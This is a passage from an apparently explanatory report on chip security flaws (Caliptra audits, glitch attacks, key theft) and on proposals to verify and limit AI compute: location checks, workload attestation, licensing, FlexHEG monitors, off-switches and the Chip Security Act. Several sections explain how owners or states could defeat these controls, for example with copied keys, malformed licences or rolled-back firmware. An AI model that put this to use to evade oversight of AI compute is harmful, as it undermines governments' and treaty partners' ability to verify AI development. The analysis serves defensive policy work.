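Developers can also run two independently written programs on the same input and compare the results. This would catch Caliptra's wrong authentication tag if the inputs include the combination that triggers it. It works poorly where correct programs may give different answers, as in key generation or ordinary ECDSA signing. Pornin's method solves this problem for signatures by computing the nonce from the key and the message, so that two correct programs produce the same signature.

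In fuzzing, a tester feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and usually waits for a crash. A silent failure causes no crash, so the tester has to give the fuzzer a rule to check, such as "the chip never runs code that differs from the signed file", and treat any violation as a failure. Purely random inputs also miss rare values, such as the zeros that would reveal a missing range check in ECDSA, unless the tester adds them. A fuzzer that leaves each file unchanged during a test would never trigger the Caliptra ROM flaw, which occurs only when the file changes between two reads.

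Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that code meets its specification for every possible input, but errors can remain in code the proof doesn't cover. Version 0.0.3 of one component of libcrux, an open-source cryptographic library with formally verified code, contained an unverified fallback for Arm platforms that lack a particular instruction. According to GitHub's *GHSA-2CGV-28VR-RV6J* (2025), the fallback passed incorrect arguments and produced wrong SHA-3 hashes. The library's post-quantum functions depend on those hashes, so they produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Version 0.0.4 fixed the error.

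A known-answer test of SHA-3 on an affected machine would almost certainly have caught this, because practically any message would have given the wrong hash. This simpler method has the advantage of testing everything that runs on the machine, including the parts nobody has proved correct.

A proof can also be correct and still not rule out a dangerous flaw. For example, a proof that Caliptra's ROM accepts a file only if the manufacturer signed it can hold even when the ROM then reads the memory again and loads something else. To rule out this flaw, the proof would have to show that the manufacturer signed the code that runs.

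### Fault injection

Some attackers cause errors in a chip by briefly disturbing its voltage, clock or electromagnetic surroundings, and testers imitate them in the laboratory. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe using such glitches against the secure boot of a device's main chip. They report that they could show "in a short time frame" that a bypass was plausible.

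Caliptra's ROM has a software defence against glitches. Protected functions raise a counter when they start and lower it when they finish, with random delays in between, and the chip halts if the count is wrong. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023), an audit of the code, found that some of the delays came too late. The ROM read an important status value twice, so that an attacker would have to corrupt both readings. The source code appeared to put a random delay between them, but in the compiled program the second reading followed the first after a fixed number of clock cycles. An attacker who could time one glitch could therefore time the other. The developers added another delay and comparison.

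Kisliakov and colleagues point out that defences of this kind only lower an attacker's success rate. If one attempt in 10,000 still succeeds and the attacker can try once a second, a successful attack takes less than three hours on average. The auditors recommended hardware sensors that detect abnormal voltage or timing. The CHIPS Alliance leaves physical countermeasures to each manufacturer, so a good laboratory result for one chip with Caliptra does not apply to another.

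### Certification

Buyers often ask for a certificate instead of test results. FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory checks a product against stated security claims. FIPS 140-3 requires known-answer tests, so certification should catch a product that lacks them or gets standard examples wrong. Certification is less likely to catch errors that its requirements do not cover. For example, Infineon's chips were certified while they generated weak keys.

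A certificate also applies to a particular version. When the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the repaired product may have to be certified again, and until then the owner has to choose between the certified version and the safer one. Slides from the CHIPS Alliance (2025) describe Caliptra, a root of trust, as "FIPS 140-3 Ready", which is a claim about the design, not a certificate. According to the alliance's specification, Caliptra doesn't need its own certificate, and certification matters only when it is part of a larger product seeking one.

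### The 2023 audit of Caliptra

The Open Compute Project started its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (SAFE) in 2023 to standardise outside reviews of data-centre firmware. An approved reviewer examines a threat model and then the product, at one of three levels. Scope 1 covers attacks from outside the component, Scope 2 adds attacks between its internal parts, and Scope 3 adds physical attacks. Kondziela and colleagues at NCC Group, an approved reviewer, stress that products do not pass or fail. The result shows only that a standardised review took place.

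NCC Group's audit of Caliptra, done at Microsoft's request, was an early example. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on it between 16 August and 14 September 2023. They read the source code of the boot ROM, the first updatable firmware and the runtime, looking for ways to bypass firmware checks, drop measurements undetected or leak secret keys.

| Severity | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | – |
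| High | 2 | The ROM checks approved firmware but runs other firmware |
| Medium | 5 | Response times reveal secret handles |
| Low | 6 | A routine for erasing memory does not always erase it |
| Informational | 13 | Build tools use outdated libraries |

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), a one-page summary, calls all 26 findings vulnerabilities. The full report says the informational findings do not describe current vulnerabilities, so 13 is a fairer count of vulnerabilities. It also says the developers had correctly fixed every finding by 13 October, but its table lists one informational finding as an accepted risk.

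Both high-severity findings concerned attestation or secure boot, but only one would have gone unnoticed. In the other, a change to one part of Caliptra's record of measurements could alter another part's signing key. The chip might then send a certificate for one key with a signature from a different key, and a verifier would reject it.

The silent case involved a hashing circuit that Caliptra shared with the rest of the chip. Caliptra did not reserve the circuit in an indivisible step, and it could read a result while another component held the circuit. A malicious component could therefore make the ROM verify a clean file and load a malicious one.

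The 2026 ROM flaw follows the same pattern through a different mechanism, so fixing the first flaw did not prevent it. Kisliakov and colleagues had praised Caliptra's mailbox hardware for preventing such attacks by copying incoming commands into internal memory. But the update routine in version 2.1 reads firmware from a staging area outside Caliptra, where that protection doesn't apply.

The audit had several limits:

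- The hardware design was not formally in scope, though the team consulted it where necessary.
- The firmware contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, in which Rust's compiler does not enforce memory safety, and the team could not review them all in the time available.
- The newest draft of a standard that Caliptra implements was private, so the team used an older one.
- The code was version 0.9, which predates the subsystem mode in which most of the 2026 flaws arise.

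The audit is therefore good evidence about the 2023 firmware but almost no evidence about the versions affected in 2026. The CHIPS Alliance still called Caliptra "OCP SAFE Audited" in its 2025 slides, so a buyer should ask which version the label refers to.

### Later reviews and minimum requirements

SAFE reviews have since spread to other parts of the server. The firmware company AMI reports that reviews of its Aptio start-up firmware and its MegaRAC firmware for management controllers were completed in 2024, and it has published short reports on both. AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) announces another review, in which the company Tetrel Security examined the code. "Compliance" overstates the result, because the programme has no pass mark. These reviews matter to GPU customers because an attacker can get into a server through its management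 controller, but the reviews do not cover the GPU.

For a root of trust, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends a hardware design review and physical tests for leaks and injected faults, which is much more than the 2023 audit covered.

Kondziela and colleagues explain that a SAFE reviewer publishes nothing unless the manufacturer asks, though Microsoft presents the short reports as accessible to the whole community. The reviewer can also refuse to issue a short report if the manufacturer provided too little information. A missing report may thus mean that nobody reviewed the product, that the review went badly, or that the manufacturer kept the report private.

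The Open Compute Project added minimum requirements, called SOLID, in January 2026. They mandate protection against old firmware and, for roots of trust, against glitches and physical leaks, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes the review service of the test-equipment company Keysight. Caliptra is the preferred root of trust. According to Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, manufacturers declare that they meet the requirements, and reviewers check these declarations during a SAFE review. A device that misses a requirement does not automatically fail, since the reviewer can explain why it is secure anyway.

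Tetrel also audits chips whose makers want to use the Caliptra trademark. These audits can check how a manufacturer has connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip, which matters because the 2026 ROM flaw is exploitable only with certain connections.

### What a count of flaws measures

Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. Such a count doesn't measure quality on its own, because it depends on both how many flaws exist and what share of them has been found. A count of 20 could come from a design with 100 flaws, of which researchers have found a fifth, or from one with 25 flaws, of which they have found four-fifths.

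Company policy also affects the total. AMD's microcode flaw has two identifiers, while Intel declined to assign any to WireTap and Battering RAM because physical attacks are outside its threat model. Intel's count also leaves out Nvidia. Outside researchers have less to examine in Nvidia's closed firmware, so a low count for a GPU would be weak evidence of safety.

Two independent reviews allow a rough estimate of what remains. If one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it found a quarter of all flaws, the total is about 60:

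20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two teams have found 30 different flaws between them, which suggests that about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Silent flaws are usually harder to find, and both teams are likely to miss the same ones.

### Repairing a chip in use

The right repair depends on which part of the chip has failed.

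| What failed | Repair | What the verifier must do |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable firmware | New firmware with a higher security version number | Raise the minimum version and drop the old fingerprint |
| The manufacturer's firmware-signing key | Revoke it and sign with the next key | Reject reports that show the old key in use |
| The attestation key of one firmware stage | Update that stage, which gives it a new key and certificate | Refuse the old certificate |
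| Boot ROM | New chips, or a workaround by another processor | Refuse the model, or accept it only with the workaround |
| Factory secret | New chips | Revoke the certificate |

Caliptra blocks old firmware by storing a minimum security version number in its fuses, which must allow for at least 64 steps. Manufacturers raise this number sparingly, partly because each increase also prevents cloud companies from returning to an earlier release when a new one malfunctions.

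Caliptra's certificates show a verifier both the firmware's own version number and the one in the fuses. If the firmware's number is 5 and the fuses' number is 3, the machine is running the repaired version but would still accept versions 3 and 4 after a restart. Manufacturers can switch off the protection against older versions with a fuse, and the chip then records the fuses' number as zero in its measurements.

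A verifier may also want to know whether a machine ran a flawed version earlier in the day. Caliptra can replace its runtime without a restart, so a machine that now runs good version C may have passed through bad version B. For this purpose the chip keeps a cumulative measurement, which starts from a fixed value *z* and hashes in each version:

A, then C: H(H(*z*, A), C)

A, then B, then C: H(H(H(*z*, A), B), C)

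The machine sends a log of its updates with the attestation report. The verifier recalculates the register's value from the log, and if the log leaves out version B, the values don't match. Version B cannot erase its own entry because it can add to the register but not reset it. However, the history goes back only to the last cold restart, and it depends on accurate measurements. A machine attacked through the 2026 ROM flaw would falsely record the approved version.

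Keys are easiest to change in the upper layers. Because Caliptra's keys depend on its firmware, a repaired runtime automatically gets new ones, which the CHIPS Alliance calls renewable security. Theft of the manufacturer's firmware-signing key is also manageable, because each chip can accept up to four such ECDSA keys and has fuses to revoke them one by one.

There are fewer ways to revoke identities lower in the chain. The alliance recommends that manufacturers run an online service where verifiers can check whether a factory identity is still valid. No such service exists for the second identity that a buyer can create with the spare fuses. Buyers have to either keep their own list of accepted identities or revoke the authority above the second identity, which also cuts off every other chip that depends on it.

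If the flaw is in the ROM or the factory secret, the owner usually has to replace the chip. AMD could repair its faulty microcode check only because another processor starts first. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that insecure AI chips may need replacing before states can rely on their security features.

### Reports signed before the disclosure

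Suppose a bank accepted an attestation report in March, and the manufacturer discloses a flaw in June. How much the bank can still trust the March report depends on what the flaw allowed an attacker to do.

If the flaw let attackers copy the attestation key, whether the bank can trust its March report depends on who could have had the key in March. The report contains the bank's own nonce, so it must have been signed then, and it can be trusted unless an attacker already knew of the flaw. A report that first appears in June with a March date can't be trusted, because anyone who has the key can write any date.

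If the flaw let altered firmware run under an approved fingerprint, the March report would have looked the same whether or not the machine was compromised. In that case, the bank can only go back to its earlier estimate of the risk.

In a third case, the firmware had a bug but the chip measured it correctly. The old reports then show which machines were running the flawed version, which is a good reason for verifiers to store the full reports and not just the "pass" result.

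A machine is exposed from the time the flawed version was installed, which may be years before the disclosure, until it starts with the repair in place. The bank should replace every password and key that it released to the machine during that time and then attest the machine again under the stricter minimum version. If the flaw could have exposed the factory secret, the bank should stop accepting the chip, because anyone who copied that secret can also sign reports for the repaired version, as Shen and Qin showed for AMD's Milan processors.

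## Proposals to verify and limit AI compute on the chip

Export controls and AI laws depend on facts about chips that governments mostly cannot check. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to check where a chip is after its sale or who uses it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) to train, but regulators have to rely on the developers' own count. A treaty that capped training runs would have the same problem.

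Smuggling has made the problem urgent in Washington. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, US authorities believe that restricted hardware worth billions of dollars has reached Chinese buyers and that Southeast Asia is an important transit point. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China.

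Several proposals would have the chip itself supply the missing evidence or enforce a limit. Their hardware requirements differ greatly. A location check needs little more than the keys GPUs already hold, while an off-switch has to keep working for years even if the owner wants it disabled.

### Location verification

In location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, checks a chip's location using the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

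1. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock, checks the signature against the chip's certificate, and works out how far away the chip can be.
4. Other servers do the same, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

If the answer takes a time *t* and the speed of light is *c*, then:

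distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 150 km of distance. If an answer reaches a server in Singapore 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the answer must come from within 1,500 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds. An owner can delay the answer, but this only makes the chip look farther away.

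Delays unrelated to cheating also widen the circle. Five milliseconds spent on signing and slow routers adds 750 km, so the method is much better at distinguishing Singapore from Shenzhen than northern Vietnam from southern China. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that it would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

The chip needs a secret key that never leaves it, a certificate that ties the key to that chip, and firmware that signs quickly. Without the certificate, one GPU in Singapore could answer verification requests on behalf of a thousand smuggled ones.

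The timing locates whatever device holds the key. If an owner copies the key to a small computer in Singapore and ships the GPU to Shenzhen, the computer can answer on time with valid signatures, and the check won't detect the move. A predictable key generator or a stolen factory secret would have the same effect. The attacks described so far took such secrets from Intel and AMD processors, not from Nvidia's GPUs.

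### Workload attestation

Confidential computing proves which program a chip is running. Workload attestation extends it to prove what the program did, which the chip's location does not reveal.

1. The developer and the regulator agree on a program that trains or tests the model and records what the rule requires, such as hashes of the training data.
2. The CPU and GPU start the program inside their TEEs and measure it.
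3. The program writes its record, and the CPU's TEE signs the record together with the measurements.
4. The regulator checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the agreed program, without seeing the data or the model's weights.

Ansari suggests that such a record could show that a safety test gave a particular result, that training did not use a prohibited dataset, or that total compute stayed below a threshold.

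All of this works only if the attestation keys stay secret and the firmware in both the CPU and GPU is sound. PAL*M, a 2026 framework for attesting properties of AI models, assumes that the CPU and GPU hardware is sound. That assumption is reasonable for research on what to attest and how, but a treaty partner could not rely on it. A developer with a CPU attestation key, like those the TEE.fail attack extracted from the memory bus, could sign a record of a training run that never happened, without running the agreed program.

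A truthful record has limits as well. It covers only the chips that took part and cannot show that the developer has no others.

Ansari rates workload attestation as needing research and development, mainly because GPU confidential computing did not support several GPUs at once. That reason is partly out of date, since Nvidia's August 2025 release notes listed a mode for eight Hopper GPUs. Scale is still a problem, because the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands of accelerators.

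Ansari describes a suggestion by researchers at RAND to count operations by adapting the H100's performance counters, which already track floating-point operations. Nvidia's confidential mode switches those counters off, so a regulator who wanted both secrecy and a count would need Nvidia to change that. Ansari also considers the counters the weakest option against a dishonest owner, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging.

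### Offline licensing

Offline licensing limits a chip's use instead of reporting it. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar arrangement commercially, called Intel On Demand, to unlock features of its processors. A licence for an accelerator could work like this:

1. The chip produces a nonce, and the owner sends it to a licensing authority with the chip's serial number. The chip needs no network connection of its own.
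2. The authority signs a licence containing both numbers and an allowance of operations.
3. The chip's firmware checks the signature with a public key stored in the chip, and checks that both numbers are its own.
4. The firmware deducts each operation from the allowance and slows the chip when nothing is left.

Unlike attestation, licensing requires the chip to store only a public key, not a secret, so an owner who reads out every bit of the chip still cannot forge a licence. The authority holds the private key, and a thief who copied it could license any number of chips.

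The owner can attack the check instead. If the firmware lacks a range check, as Espressif's boot ROM does, the chip might accept a licence with a malformed signature. If the chip accepts old firmware, the owner can return to a version that does not require a licence. If the chip's random number generator always returns the same value, as on one AMD chip, a single licence works for ever. The authority might not notice, because a chip that stops requesting licences looks like one that has broken down, and a careful cheat would keep requesting them.

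The size of the allowance shows how many chips would have to fail before it mattered. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, that comes to:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²¹ operations

A training run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take the monthly allowances of about 10,000 chips. The authority can tolerate tampering with a few chips, but not a flaw that lets users bypass the limit on all of them.

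In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) write that a firmware update might add licensing to accelerators already in use. They suggest granting each new licence only after auditors have evidence that earlier use followed the rules. The update would need the manufacturer's signature and would depend on the chip's existing secure boot, which they note can be vulnerable to voltage glitches.

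### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne's main proposal, FlexHEG, adds a dedicated guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator and a secure enclosure that protects against physical tampering. The processor has an open design that outsiders can audit. In the version they propose for more robust guarantees, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path, perhaps inside its network card.

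1. Data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor.
2. The processor checks the work against the agreed rules, such as a cap on training operations.
3. It signs a statement that the work complied, or blocks work that does not.
4. It accepts new rules only if enough of the agreed parties have approved them.
5. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the enclosure either keeps visible evidence or disables the accelerator permanently.

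The choice in the last step depends on whether the promise concerns past or future use. Petrie and Aarne consider visible evidence sufficient for claims about past use, provided that nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. If an owner has opened a tenth of the enclosures and an inspector examines 30 at random, the chance of finding at least one opened enclosure is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. A promise about future use needs the stronger response, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosure openly and keep using the device.

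The guarantee processor needs a secret key to sign its statements, further keys for encrypted links to other guarantee processors, and the public keys of everyone who may approve new rules. Its firmware is the most likely source of an undetected failure. Ansari reports that another FlexHEG paper recommends building the processor on an open root of trust such as Caliptra. If the processor inherited a flaw like the one in Caliptra's 2026 ROM, altered firmware could run under the approved fingerprint and certify any workload as compliant. Inspecting a sample of devices would not detect this, because the enclosure would still be intact.

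Time is the other obstacle. Petrie and Aarne want the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building now. They estimate that adding the hardware to leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding a separate device to existing accelerators would be faster, but an owner could detach it more easily. Nvidia's confidential mode also blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly, so some of these add-ons would need Nvidia's help.

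### Embedded off-switches

Ansari describes a design by Petrie that moves the licence check from firmware into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the accelerator. Each block controls a piece of logic that the chip needs to function.

1. The block generates a nonce from its own source of electrical noise.
2. The authority returns a signed licence.
3. The block checks the licence with a public key fixed in the silicon and adds to its usage allowance.
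4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the block halts its piece of logic, and the resulting faults make the chip useless.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add protection against glitches and leaks.

The large number of blocks protects against physical attack. If a laboratory needed ten minutes to disable each one, a chip with 10,000 blocks would take 69 days. But the blocks are copies of one another, so they all share any design error. If one block wrongly accepts a malformed licence, they all will, and the chip will continue to work normally. The blocks have no updatable firmware for an attacker to replace, but this also means the manufacturer could not repair such an error in chips already sold.

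Nvidia sold the CMP 170HX, a card for mining cryptocurrency, with built-in limits on compute and memory. In September 2026, researchers reported that the card's full compute and memory had been restored. Nvidia had not designed the limits for treaty verification, so their failure is weak evidence about circuits built to resist a state, but better evidence against relying on ordinary product restrictions to verify a treaty.

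### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main reservation |
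|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware | Someone might build equipment to fake locations |
| Workload attestation | Requires R&D | Scale, and leaks through power use and timing |
| Licensing | Near-term on existing commercial TEEs; requires R&D to withstand states | The owner has physical possession |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Unknown cost of passing all data through one processor |
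| Off-switches | Requires R&D | New hardware takes years to design and to replace the old |

Ansari based the ratings on published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed, and did not test any hardware. The ratings measure how close a mechanism is to existing, not how it would fail. Location software has the best rating of the five, but a copied key defeats it without leaving evidence.

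Ansari rates remote disablement as requiring R&D technically but as speculative politically, because countries that import chips would resist giving a foreign government the power to switch off their chips. Some designs would require the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked these out in detail.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has focused on tracking where chips are. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips for physics experiments, first wanted regulators to require tracking and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, has kept only the tracking requirement, in a flexible form.

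Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the Act cleared its last hurdle before inclusion in the annual defence bill on 3 December 2026. Congress had yet to release the final text or vote on it. Eastland's sources called the changes minimal but did not specify them. The wording had already changed between the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June.

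| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement for exported chips | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | A mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Later studies | Include workload verification and altering smuggled chips | Mention neither |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | No instruction to require them |
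| Waiver | None | Possible if several conditions hold, including an undue burden on US competitiveness |

Under the June text, a company could comply through periodic on-site audits, statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or timed signals to a landmark server. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The Commerce Department could address it by ordering inspections at short notice.

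Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing ties a chip's operation to its location). This clause does not forbid the Secretary of Commerce from requiring such mechanisms, and another clause preserves the Secretary's existing powers under export law. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, which goes further than the June wording.

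According to the same list, the Act does not direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that require physical changes to hardware. The first checks will therefore probably rely on the keys and firmware that chips already have. The final rule may also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be. That would catch a missing chip unless its key had been copied, in which case the copy would keep confirming the expected location and no report would be made. The later studies might find such a weakness, since they must estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale.

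Location rules also miss anyone who rents the chips from abroad. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A landmark server cannot enforce this rule, because a chip rented from abroad may still be where its owner says it is.

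### Nvidia's software and its objections

Nvidia has built its own location tool. NVIDIA (2026) presents Fleet Intelligence as a tool for monitoring and optimising large groups of GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's servers collects data without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's tracking software estimates locations from such data and network delays.

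The tool was initially optional for customers. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software from neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

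Fleet Intelligence should detect when a GPU disappears from a customer's inventory. It is less convincing as a safeguard against a customer who wants to deceive Nvidia, because that customer controls the servers it runs on. TecnoAndroid says the tool includes cryptographic attestation for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, but mentions none for Hopper. Attestation can confirm that a GPU is genuine, but on its own it doesn't prove that the surrounding software reported the delays accurately. Nvidia has not explained how it will verify locations during audits.

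Nvidia has been much firmer in rejecting control over its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, because attackers could exploit them. He accepted optional tools that the user controls, such as those that find a lost phone. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds, but Jacobs notes that it cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour.

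In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replied that working prototypes already ran on H100s and that chips already send out data on temperature and power. It added that the industry could not reasonably demand proof at global scale while opposing deployment. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

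The announcement of 30 November largely settles the feasibility argument in the supporters' favour, at least for cooperative customers. Reber's warning is stronger against off-switches than against location checks, because off-switches and licences add the power to stop a chip and location checks do not. CAIS Action Fund also points out that the Act allows on-site audits instead of location checks. Anyone who could keep new licences from reaching a data centre, such as a hostile government or a criminal who disabled the authority's computers, could halt its work without breaking any cryptography.

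### Deterring a smuggler and resisting a state

How much security a mechanism needs depends on what cheating is worth. A smuggler is in business, so a check works if it makes each chip cost more to divert than the diversion earns:

*F* / *n* + *m* + *pL* > *G*

Here *F* is the one-off cost of finding a way to bypass the check, *n* is the number of chips, and *m* is the extra cost per chip. *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* is the resulting loss, and *G* is the gain per chip. Suppose the gain is $10,000 and the risk of being caught is negligible. A software trick that costs $1 million to develop adds only $1,000 to the cost of each of 1,000 chips, so smuggling is still profitable. If the bypass instead requires a laboratory procedure that costs $20,000 per chip, smuggling loses money.

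Export enforcement does not require certainty about any single GPU. Cheap location software can therefore be worth having even though experts could defeat it, as long as they would have to do so separately on each chip. The software also raises *p*, because a missing chip attracts attention.

A state that wants to hide a training run from its treaty partners may tamper with chips even if doing so costs more than their resale price. Ansari argues that even states would struggle to open and edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing. Ansari therefore recommends that verification, like nuclear inspections, aim to ensure that tampering leaves evidence rather than rely on unbreakable hardware.

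That standard suits physical attacks, such as those using a drill or a microscope, but does much less against flaws that can be exploited without altering the hardware. A state that found one malformed licence that every chip accepts could unlock the 10,000 chips it needs for a month-long run of 10²⁵ operations, and an inspector who opened them all would find nothing wrong.

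## Verification that does not rest on one chip

If every chip accepts the same forged licence, or an owner has copied an attestation key, only evidence from outside the chip can reveal the cheating. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or "verification layers", for checking AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They consider the layer built on the chip's own security features uniquely hard to secure.

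### One chip for two jobs

On-chip verification uses the same chips to run AI workloads and to produce the evidence about them. Strengthening the security features may therefore require delaying or replacing the whole accelerator, or changing its supply chain. Manufacturers compete on speed and release dates, so they have little reason to do this. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security.

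A flaw in the silicon is also expensive to remove. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million GPUs, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. A separate monitoring device costs far less to replace, and its designers can put security first.

Their claim that Nvidia's GPUs lack a region dedicated exclusively to security looks too strong, because Gu and colleagues found separate security processors in Hopper. The rest of the argument has held up well since the report appeared in July 2025. TEE.fail and the flaw in Caliptra's boot ROM, both disclosed later, can't be fixed in existing chips by any update.

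### The six layers

Each layer is supposed to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that several together provide redundancy.

| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The code, data and results of each workload | On sale in basic form, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Simple taps could go into existing data centres; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
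| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Owners could add sensors to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | Nearly ready |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and accidental disclosures | Established elsewhere, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted communications and hacked computers | In use already, with uncertain effectiveness |

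The last three layers rely on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. OpenAI listed 287 contributors for GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A state could confine a violation to a small, closely watched team, and automation may reduce the number of people a project needs. But these layers also protect the technical ones, because somebody has to find the hardware flaw, open the chips or alter the design, and any of those people might talk.

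### The case for starting with existing chips

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose building FlexHEG, a tamper-proof monitoring system, on features that chips already have. They expect US export controls and commercial demand for model security to drive the development of most of its components. Confidential computing, for example, already exists because customers wanted to protect their models and data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues accept that early versions of FlexHEG may have to compromise on security.

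On-chip features have advantages in cost and speed. A firmware update can reach a million chips over a network, while outside monitoring with small margins of error might need a sensor or tap for every chip. Baker and colleagues accept that this could mean making and installing millions of devices, and that on-chip features give the clearest view because outside devices have to infer what a chip is doing.

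Being able to retrofit existing chips with a firmware update is less of an advantage, since owners can also add sensors and taps to them. Unlike a firmware update, a sensor works without the chip manufacturer's cooperation.

The two groups mainly disagree about what to do first. Petrie and colleagues would start with commercial features and strengthen them, while Baker and colleagues suggest that robust on-chip verification may have to come later, after simpler methods. For export controls, starting with existing chips seems right, because even a weak check makes smuggling more expensive. A treaty partner has more to lose from a weak check, since it may restrain its own AI development based on false evidence.

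### Taps on the network

A network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world.

1. The device intercepts the traffic, preferably at a point where the data centre has already decrypted it.
2. It rewrites unused or arbitrary fields in the packet headers and evens out the timing, so that neither can carry a hidden message.
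3. It computes a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the verifier. The owner stores the content.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The owner sends the matching content to a secure facility, which checks it and repeats the computation.

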